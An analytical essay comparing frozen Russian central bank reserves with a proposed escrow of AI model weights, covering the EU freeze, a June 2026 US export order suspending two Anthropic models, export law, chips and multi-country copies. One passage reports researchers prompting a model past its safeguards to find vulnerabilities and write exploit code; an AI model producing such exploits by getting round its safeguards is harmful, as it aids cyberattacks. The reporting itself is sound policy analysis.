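# Frozen sovereign reserves and escrowed AI model weights: how far the comparison holds

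## What is a frozen reserve, and what would escrowed weights be?

Central bank reserves are the foreign currency, securities and gold that a state's central bank holds, often through institutions abroad. Governments have several times ordered those institutions to stop paying out another state's reserves, which is called a freeze, or immobilisation. Weight escrow is a possible arrangement in which a trustee would hold the files that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model, known as its weights. The trustee would have to hand them to a named state if, for example, that state lost its access to the model. The government whose law binds the trustee could forbid the handover. Governments have done this with money, so the history of frozen reserves may help predict what would happen to escrowed weights, but only as far as the two assets are alike. The likeness is imperfect because anyone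 who holds the weights can copy them, a trustee can deliver them early in encrypted form, newer models make them less valuable, and their spread may be dangerous.

### How a freeze works

A central bank keeps reserves so that it can pay for imports, service foreign debt and support its own currency in a crisis. It can keep gold in a vault at home, but most of its other reserves have to be held abroad to be spendable. A euro bond is now an entry in the books of a securities depository, and a euro deposit is a debt that a bank owes to its customer. To sell the bond or spend the deposit, the central bank has to send an instruction to an institution inside the euro financial system.

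The custodian is the institution that holds the asset for the central bank, and the host state is the state whose law binds the custodian. In the Russian case, the main custodian is Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and settles trades for banks, central banks and other investors.

A freeze starts with an order to everyone under the host state's law. Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the EU's latest such order, prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of assets of the Central Bank of Russia, or of bodies acting for it such as the Russian National Wealth Fund. The custodian stops acting on the owner's instructions because it cannot stay in business while defying the law of the place where it works, so no official has to collect the assets. Euroclear's *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026) describe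 applying international sanctions as "a key obligation".

The frozen Russian portfolio still generates cash. When one of its bonds pays interest or matures, the issuer pays Euroclear as before, but Euroclear now has to keep the money instead of passing it on. This cash has built up on Euroclear Bank's balance sheet. According to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), €202 billion of the bank's €241 billion balance sheet, or about 84%, related to sanctioned Russian assets at the end of June.

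The regulation does not change who owns the central bank's assets, which it describes as a claim against financial institutions in the Union, but the same clause treats the cash accumulating at the custodian as not belonging to the central bank. Russia still owns the claim but cannot collect on it. Confiscation would mean taking the claim itself, which the EU has not done. As Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) explains, the EU takes a large part of the extra profit that Euroclear earns by investing the blocked cash.

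Article 4 of the regulation bars anyone in the EU from satisfying a Russian claim for compensation arising from the freeze, including a claim under a financial guarantee. It also bars EU courts from enforcing any judgment or arbitral award that Russia obtains over the freeze. The central bank may still ask a court to review whether the custodian's refusal to perform was lawful. This article matters as much to the design of an escrow as the ban on transfers, because a promise to release weights is a contract, and a host state that can forbid the release can also block damages for failing to make it.

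### The freeze of Russia's reserves

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and other governments froze Russia's reserves within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (2026) puts the total at about €300 billion, with more than €180 billion of it at Euroclear. The United States had frozen Iranian assets in 1979 and Afghan assets in 2021 largely on its own. But the issuers of the dollar, euro, pound and yen acted together against Russia, so it had nothing to gain from shifting money among those currencies.

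For almost four years, the EU's part of the freeze rested on sanctions that member states had to renew unanimously every six months, so a single government could in principle have ended it by withholding its vote. On 12 December 2025 the Council added another prohibition under Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which needs only a qualified majority. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the freeze now holds even if the older sanctions end, with no vote every six months. The Council justified the new prohibition on economic grounds, saying that money released to Russia would prolong the war and pay for sabotage and cyberattacks against member states, and that the Union would bear the cost.

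Reporters tend to call this freeze indefinite, as does the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The word in the regulation is "temporary". Both descriptions are defensible, because the measure has no end date but does have end conditions, and all of them must hold together:

- Russia ceases its war of aggression against Ukraine.
- Russia pays enough in reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic or financial harm to the Union.
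- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the economies of the Union and its members.

The European Commission must review the situation every year, starting by the end of 2026, but the freeze ends only when the Council amends the regulation. A finance ministry whose reserves were frozen this way would have to plan without the money for years.

Euroclear's nine-month report of 30 October 2026 lists €204 billion in Russian assets at the end of September. The Kyiv Independent treats the whole sum as the Russian government's. Euroclear's half-year results use a wider category, "sanctioned Russian assets", and Berliner Zeitung attributes a large part of the sum, but not all of it, to the central bank's reserves. It is safer to read €204 billion as an upper limit on the reserves at Euroclear than as their exact size.

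### Model weights, and who would hold them

Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, describes an AI model's weights as billions of numerical parameters that the developer adjusts during training until the model can handle language, code or images. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Most leading companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, so a customer loses access if the company stops answering. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

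A state that relies on private models from abroad can lose access to them overnight, as most of the world did in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, by letter on 12 June to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until it had export licences to offer them to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with added safeguards, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved US institutions. The government never published the order. At a G7 lunch in June attended by President Trump, President Macron of France warned that America's customers and its AI companies would be harmed if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

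Some states accept this exposure because they cannot afford the alternative. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. A state might also have agreed, as its side of an international bargain, not to build frontier models (the most capable of their time). In either case, it would want some assurance that the supply will not stop, and a copy of the weights held by a trustee could be one such assurance.

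A state can protect itself more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model now. Mondaq reports that US government evaluators put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A state that accepts that lag and the legal risks of Chinese models doesn't need a trustee. An escrow would add the capabilities that the best private model has and the best open one lacks.

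Suppose an American developer deposits its weights with a trustee in Singapore for the benefit of Brazil. The developer supplies the files and, under a good contract, each new version as it appears. The trustee checks that the files are the real model, stores them, and denies access to everyone, including Brazil. The contract names a release trigger, such as thirty days in which Brazilian users cannot reach the model for any reason except unpaid bills. If that happens, Brazil gives notice, the trustee or an arbitrator confirms the event, and the trustee hands over the weights, which Brazil then runs on chips it owns or rents. Brazil is the beneficiary and Singapore the host state. The United States, as the developer's state, may have no role in the contract, but it has considerable power over the developer.

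The release trigger is hard to write. A thirty-day clause would have released Mythos but not Fable, whose suspension lasted nineteen days. A ten-day clause would have released both, even though the dispute over Fable was about to end, and a developer seems unlikely to sign that.

The trustee corresponds to Euroclear in the Russian case, and Singapore to Belgium and the EU. Brazil's position differs somewhat from Russia's, because Russia placed its own property with the custodian, whereas Brazil would never have owned the weights and would have only a conditional right to receive them. Russia's dispute was with the jurisdictions holding its assets, but Brazil's would most likely be with the United States, and both countries could put pressure on Singapore as a third party.

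### Existing proposals

Escrow appears in the literature on AI and international security, but with a different deposit and aim. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative answers is that it could hand money, other assets or computing chips to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. They see three difficulties. If the third party returns the deposit on a schedule, an aggressive government can wait for the last instalment and then attack. A deposit large enough to deter may be more than any government would hand over, especially since powerful AI could create fortunes far larger than today's. Finally, a United States with such powerful AI might take the deposit back by force, although the third party could destroy it at the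 first sign of an attack.

Patell and Guest suggest using chips to address the problem of timing. The United States would house a large number of chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and keep using them remotely for as long as it behaved. If it did not, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

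Patell and Guest's deposit serves as a hostage, so it could be anything the United States would hate to lose, provided the host is able to seize it. In a weight escrow, the deposit is the thing promised to the beneficiary. The host's power to seize it is then a defect, because the beneficiary needs a host that cannot or will not keep the weights for itself.

Belfield's proposal is closer in that it concerns model weights, but its arrangement is less like escrow. He sketches a joint frontier project of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. Members could use the resulting model through a central service. If systems were secure enough, the project could instead transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and run it for local users. He likens this transfer to an enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium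 to power stations. He also wants inspectors, as there are for uranium, but here their job would be to stop licensees from copying the weights or retraining the model into something dangerous.

In Belfield's scheme, the licensed body has the weights from the start and doesn't have to wait for a trigger. There is therefore no trustee in a third country whom the host country could command. But this also means the weights can leak from any member country. In 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company met even the third of the five security levels that the research institute RAND had defined for protecting weights.

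Companies have begun to build something that resembles an escrow. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released for developers whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign" clouds inside a country's legal borders. The weights are encrypted in transit, and a key broker releases the decryption key only after the customer's machines prove that they meet conditions the developer approved. The developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change. The standard is still a developer preview, and its public test suite uses synthetic evidence and does not check real hardware. More importantly, the standard protects the developer's power to refuse access, which a beneficiary would want an escrow to remove.

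A limited search of the news up to October 2026 found no actual escrow of frontier weights between states, though it would have missed a confidential one. Without a known case to study, anyone predicting how a host would behave has to reason from some other asset.

### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the reasoning from reserves to weights goes like this:

1. When relations have broken down badly enough, host states have frozen reserves that other states kept with custodians under their law, and the owners' title did not prevent it.
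2. A trustee holding weights would be under some host state's law in the same way.
3. An order to that trustee would be enough to keep the weights from the beneficiary, which would have no other way to get them.
4. The block would do the beneficiary serious harm even if the host lifted it later.
5. In the crisis that sets off the release trigger, the host would have at least as much reason to block the release as earlier hosts had to freeze reserves, and no more to lose by it.
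6. So the host will probably block the release when the beneficiary most needs it, and escrow is a poor guarantee of access.

Copying casts doubt on premises 2 and 3. A bank balance is a rival good, meaning that only one party can have it at a time, whereas a file can be copied. A developer could deposit identical copies in five countries, so an order blocking release in one country would leave four copies available. Encrypted pre-delivery also casts doubt on premise 3. The beneficiary would receive an encrypted copy at the outset and the key on release, so the host could block only the key.

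Under premise 4, ageing hurts the beneficiary. A euro returned after three years has lost only what inflation took, whereas a three-year-old model may hardly be worth running. Ageing could also weaken premise 5, because a host has less reason to withhold a model that newer ones have surpassed. The danger that the weights will spread strengthens premise 5. The EU justified its freeze by what Russia would do with the money, and a host could make the same argument more plausibly about files that might help someone mount a cyberattack. Ownership also bears on premise 5, because a host may face milder consequences for withholding something the beneficiary never owned than for withholding another state's property.

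Premise 1 is only about money, so none of these differences affects it. Its weakness is that it considers only the reserves that were frozen and ignores all those left alone in the same depositories during ordinary disputes. The EU acted only after a full-scale invasion on its own border, in a conflict that it regarded as an attack on its own economy and security. Singapore, in the example above, would be deciding whether to join someone else's dispute. Even if weights behaved exactly like money, premise 5 would not follow from premise 1 without the further claim that the host will side with the developer's state or give in to it.

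## Can a government block weights the way it freezes money?

The argument from precedent is strongest on the order itself. A trustee in Singapore would have the same reason as Euroclear to obey an order from its host state, whether the trustee holds bonds or files.

No government is known to have given such an order to a trustee of weights. But in June 2026 the United States gave a similar order to a developer, which obeyed within hours.

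### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos went with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

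On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by publishing rules that apply to everyone, but an is-informed letter lets it tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no licence, so the requirement worked as a ban. It had roughly ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

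Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to impose controls on every foreign person.

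The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. That definition would include the government of Brazil. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

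The government's stated reason was fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail badly enough to give a user a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

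Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the flaw as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor, already known and within reach of other public models. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process with clear rules, and argued that the standard applied to Fable would halt nearly every new frontier model. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These were the company's own tests of its own product, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. Relations with the administration were already strained. According to Reuters, the administration had put Anthropic on a national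 security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The public record doesn't show how much of the order was about cyberattacks and how much was about Anthropic. That uncertainty is a reason for caution for a state considering escrow, because an order based on contested facts stopped the supply as completely as a well-founded one would have.

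Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its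 promises.

The licence requirement lasted 18 days. When it ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos, so the end of the legal prohibition did not by itself restore that access.

### How good a precedent it is

The June order is very strong evidence that a government can override a private contract for AI. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, which asserts a "contractual right and license" to use the model. The contract had not kept Fable running past the first evening. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government had the full benefit of it during the weeks when its legality was in doubt.

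The order was also easy to give. Lutnick's letter needed only his signature, while the EU's latest freeze of Russian assets needed a qualified majority of member states in the Council. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee in July that, unlike ordinary licence decisions, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added, according to S&P Global (2026), that AI companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

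The order is weaker evidence about escrow in particular, because it stopped a service. Lutnick acted three days after the launch and still cut off all further use. If Anthropic had given the files to foreign governments on 9 June, the same order would have come three days too late to stop the transfer.

A government that wants to block an escrow therefore has to act before the handover. Most contracts would give it time to do so. If the arbitrator in the Brazilian example has two weeks to confirm the trigger, Singapore and the United States can use that time to intervene. The confirmation step protects the developer from false claims, but it also gives notice to anyone who might want to stop a valid one.

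The June order also had no target state, so it reveals little about when the United States would single out one country. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes it as a general withdrawal of a product from foreign markets, which hit allies and adversaries alike. The paper's example of a targeted cut-off is smaller and less clear. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision. It corrected its evidence after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service altogether.

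The damage from the June order may not deter Washington from blocking an escrow release, which would probably do it less harm. Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden leaks broke in 2013, compares the order's damage to allies' trust with what followed those leaks. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts some 46 countries already putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own, and expects the cut-off to encourage more. The order affected everybody because Anthropic sells access with no means of sorting its users by nationality. An escrow has one named beneficiary, so blocking a release to Brazil would leave service intact for American customers and every other ally.

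The short duration is not reassuring either, because Anthropic could end the dispute by changing what the government objected to. It trained a filter, made its promises and got its models back. A trustee has nothing comparable to offer. If the United States objected to Brazil having the weights at all, only Brazil could satisfy it, and the dispute would look more like the one over Russia's reserves, where release depends on what Russia does.

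Russia has a published list of the conditions for ending the freeze, and Anthropic's customers had no equivalent. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the licence requirement and who would decide. In the same letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Spencer Fane reads the 30 June letter as still containing no defined criteria for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

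Anthropic's customers had substitutes. The company's older models stayed available throughout, and Chinese developers released strong open-weight models in the days around the ban, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which doesn't claim that these matched Mythos. Russia had fewer alternatives because it faced a joint freeze. A single government can withhold one company's model, but a comparable block on all frontier models would need the cooperation of every state with a leading developer, including China.

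### Why weights are easier to control than access

Most of the legal doubts about the June order concern remote access. When somebody in Brazil sends a question to a model in Virginia, it is far from obvious that anyone has exported the model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as falling outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

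These doubts would be little help to the beneficiary of an escrow, because the trustee would be handing over files, which is much closer to what export controls were written for. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, since they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. But the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce never identified the item for which the two models were required. A lawyer for Brazil could make the same objection about weights, though it would be narrower than the one Legion could make about remote access.

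The United States already has a rule written for weights, though its status is odd. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the entry covers the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Sending these weights to anyone in any country requires a licence. BIS said it would judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the security the recipient agreed to. It wanted the best American weights stored abroad only under stringent security, a condition that an escrow in Singapore could in principle have met.

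Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026. It found that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed to rescind the rule, which therefore remained legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Many lawyers have written since the announcement as if the original rule were gone, as Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay do.

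A developer that shipped weights to a Singaporean trustee under these conditions would probably hear nothing from BIS. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned after the GAO decision that exporters remained exposed, because the government has five years to pursue a violation. A later administration could start enforcing the rule, and the present one can act against any particular company by letter. The analyst Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that it was odd for the administration to leave the existing model controls unenforced while imposing new ones on Anthropic.

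An escrowed model could eventually fall outside Entry 4E091 without anyone granting a licence. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry exempts any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model whose weights have been published, so the threshold rises as open-weight models grow. But the escrowed model would become exempt only after someone had published a model trained with more computation, by which time the escrowed one might be worth little to the beneficiary. An is-informed letter has no such threshold.

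### Copies held outside the United States

Suppose that the developer has already deposited the files, with a licence, and that Singapore is content to let Brazil have them. One might expect the United States to have lost its say. Under its own law it has not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the export regulations that sets their scope, covers "all U.S. origin items wherever located". BIS defines a re-export as a transfer of a covered item from one foreign country to another, or to a foreign national. The claim follows the files through each stage of the escrow:

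- The developer's deposit in Singapore is an export.
- The trustee's release to Brazil is a re-export.
- If the Brazilian government passes the files to a local company to run, that is an in-country transfer.
- If a Brazilian laboratory retrains the model and shares the result with Argentina, the new version stays under US control when controlled American software makes up more than 25% of its value, and a model built on frontier weights probably would exceed that.

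The regulations exclude published software, so a state that downloads an open-weight model is not subject to them, but one that relies on escrow is, because escrowed weights are secret. Choosing a developer from another country may not avoid the regulations, because the 2025 rule added a provision for weights produced abroad using specified American technology. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes this provision as a new foreign-direct-product rule.

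A licence issued at the start could cover both the deposit and the release. Brazil should insist on such a licence, since one for the deposit alone would leave it dependent on a second decision during a crisis. But Chavez points out that under existing rules the government can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

The United States has only part of this power over money. It has no general claim over a gold bar in Singapore just because an American once owned it. Its power over dollars abroad comes from how dollar payments work. A foreign bank that wants to send dollars usually needs a correspondent account, an account at an American bank that makes and receives the payments for it. The US government can order the American bank to close that account. This power is very strong, but it depends on an American institution having to act whenever the money moves.

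A trustee in Singapore can send a file to Brasília without any American having to act. The United States has a broader legal claim over weights than over money, but less physical control once the weights have left the country. To enforce the claim, it would have to threaten the trustee, and cutting off access to dollars would be an obvious threat. Chavez describes what happened to MBaer, a Swiss bank that the US Treasury proposed to cut off from correspondent accounts in February 2026. The next day, the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, though the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble at home, so the US proposal doesn't explain the whole collapse. Still, few trustees could do business internationally under that threat.

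A trustee could also face contradictory orders. The US regulations state that compliance with them does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law. If a Singaporean court ordered the release and BIS prohibited it, the trustee would break one country's law whatever it did. A neutral host removes the risk that the host itself wants to block the release, but the developer's state might still want to. The beneficiary would therefore do better with a trustee that has no American owners, staff or bank accounts, if a competent one exists.

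### Chips

Weights do nothing until somebody loads them into the memory of suitable chips. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, its files take up two terabytes, which can be stored cheaply on one ordinary hard drive. To run the model at a useful speed, however, all two terabytes should be in the fast memory attached to the processors. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of such memory, the model needs 20 chips. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits reduces this to 10 chips, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to 5, at some risk to the quality of the answers. Every conversation in progress takes up more memory.

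A few dozen chips is not many for a government, but serving a whole country would take far more. If one 20-chip cluster could handle 500 people at once (an invented figure), 50,000 simultaneous users would need 100 clusters, or 2,000 chips. A government that cannot stop Brazil from running the model may still be able to limit its use to a few ministries and laboratories.

The reserve precedent applies to chips with few changes, because a chip is a rival good with a physical location and a government can license its sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to certain countries since October 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to more countries of concern and, for some chips, to buyers anywhere that are headquartered in one of them. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to China. The 2025 rule would have required a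 licence to export advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions for approved buyers, but this is part of what Commerce has declined to enforce.

The location of the chips matters as much as the location of gold. Chips that Brazil rents from an American cloud company are like reserves at a foreign custodian, because the US government can order the company to stop serving Brazil. Chips in a Brazilian data centre are more like gold in the central bank's own vault, which no foreign government can lock. However, chips are less durable than gold because they fail and become outdated. Chavez also observes that even a locally owned service may depend on American software, updates and support. A state serious about escrow would have to buy its chips before the crisis, but it could use them to run open-weight models in the meantime.

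This partly supports the third premise of the argument from precedent, that an order to the trustee is enough to keep the model from the beneficiary. Even if copying or early delivery makes that order useless, a beneficiary without its own chips gains very little, and the United States could refuse to supply it with chips without the trustee's cooperation.

### Can the United States promise not to intervene?

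The United States has made one promise about chips, to the United Arab Emirates. The two countries have an AI partnership with security standards, audits and joint oversight. Its main purpose so far has been to keep American technology from leaking to others. Chavez reports that the Trump administration promised the Emirates continued access to American chips for as long as they keep to the security terms, and that officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. The promise is not a law. The administration that made it would judge whether the Emirates had kept to the terms, and a later administration could drop it. Chavez thinks that breaking such a public commitment without a compelling reason would have consequences. That seems right, but the prospect of consequences is a much weaker constraint than a legal prohibition.

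Chavez argues more broadly that only Washington can give the assurance foreign customers want. American companies have tried to give it themselves. Microsoft, for example, has promised to contest any order to suspend its European operations and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to stop service. This backup arrangement is close to software escrow. Chavez concludes that such measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, but cannot stop it, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

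He proposes that the United States do this in stages, first by writing limits into individual export deals. These would be a short list of permitted reasons for a cut-off, notice and a chance to fix the problem in ordinary cases, and continued service for things like health care even during a full cut-off. Congress would later put the limits into statute. He argues that without this step, the limits would be temporary even though the power to cut off service is permanent. His example is President Biden's 2023 order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

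The proposal has two weaknesses as a foundation for escrow. First, Chavez would extend it only to allies and trusted partners, the states least likely to face a cut-off aimed at them. A state on poor terms with Washington would have the most use for a trustee but would get nothing. Second, the reasons he would accept for a cut-off include a serious security breach, the theft of weights and "similar damaging actions", and a government in a bitter dispute with the beneficiary would probably find that one of them applied. A statute would make that harder and give the beneficiary grounds for a challenge in court, but it would not stop the government from blocking the files while the court considered the case.

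The most durable American commitment in Chavez's account concerns satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately. It stopped in 2000, a decision a later president could have reversed, and in 2007 it committed to building its future satellites without the ability to do so. Once those satellites are in orbit, a president cannot degrade their signal in that way. An escrow is a weaker commitment as long as the trustee still has something to hand over when the crisis comes.

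## Does keeping copies in several countries defeat a freeze?

A central bank that fears a freeze can spread its reserves over several countries. The beneficiary of an escrow could similarly ask for copies of the weights to be kept in, say, Singapore, Canada and Japan, so that no single government's order could block access to all of them. This works much better for weights than for money if the host countries decide separately, but most of the advantage disappears if they act together.

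### Rival and fungible

Only one party can hold a given euro at a time, so a central bank that moves a deposit from Frankfurt to Zurich escapes an order in Germany but becomes exposed to one in Switzerland. Apart from gold, most reserves are also somebody's debt, so a government can forbid the debtor to pay. Model weights can be copied, so adding a copy in another country leaves the existing copies in place.

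A good is fungible if any equal amount of the same kind can replace it. Euros are fungible, so a state that cannot reach its frozen euros can earn new ones from exports or borrow them. Suppose a central bank keeps €100 billion in equal parts with five hosts and two of them freeze their shares. If it can borrow the missing €40 billion at 5%, the freeze costs it a painful but bearable €2 billion a year. But it needs a willing lender. OMFIF's *Geoeconomics will loom large in reserve manager decisions* (2023), from a central-banking think tank, suggests that China could be a financial lifeline for blacklisted states. The renminbi is not fully convertible, but its holders can spend it freely on trade with China.

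Weights are fungible only between copies of the same model. Any one of the five copies will do, but a state that cannot get that model cannot make up the shortage with an equal quantity of a different one. How much this matters depends on the work. The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* argues that a government able to switch easily between several frontier models loses little when one is cut off, which is plausible for everyday work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that much of cyber defence, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

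For the hardest tasks, an open-weight model may be a poor replacement for the escrowed one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test, published in July 2026, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used program that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 never succeeded in running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the vulnerabilities. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. A state that wanted the escrowed model for finding such flaws in its own systems would have had no good replacement. Even an adequate replacement may not stay available, since Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that same month.

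Copying therefore makes escrow safer than reserves, but a successful block is worse because the weights have no substitute. A central bank facing a partial freeze can replace what it loses at a price, while a beneficiary whose hosts all refuse can neither get the weights nor replace them.

### Five hosts, deciding separately or together

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each of five hosts would block with probability 0.4, independently of the others.

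If each of five countries independently has a 40% chance of blocking access, a central bank that splits its reserves equally among them keeps 60% on average, the same as with a single custodian. Splitting only makes extreme results rarer: the chance of losing everything falls from 40% to 1%, and the chance of keeping everything falls from 60% to 8%. The beneficiary of an escrow needs only one copy of the weights. If each country hosts a copy, the chance that all five block release is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the chance that at least one releases the weights is about 99%.

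Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that all five hosts block together, perhaps because they belong to the same alliance or because one powerful state pressures them all. Each host's overall probability of blocking stays at 0.4. If q is the probability that a host blocks when there is no joint block, then 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.4, so q is 1/7. The chance of at least one release is now 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)⁵), or about 70%.

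One copy would have given 60%, so the four extra copies add ten percentage points instead of 39. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second copy. No number of copies can raise the chance of release above 70%, because every host refuses in the other 30% of cases. The central bank is also worse off, because its chance of losing everything is now 30%, though it still keeps 60% on average.

Because the 2022 freeze was joint, this second calculation deserves more weight than the first. Central banks also seem to care about the difference. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, find that financial sanctions by the main reserve-issuing economies are associated with a higher share of gold in central bank reserves. They also find some evidence that sanctions by several countries have a larger effect than sanctions by one, since a state at odds with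 a single issuer can move into another issuer's currency. Gold is harder to spend, and Coimbra, Pinchetti and colleagues (2026) model holding it as giving up liquidity for protection against sanctions. Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner (2026), writing after gold reached record prices in late 2025, examine the same motive in creditor countries that fear seizure abroad.

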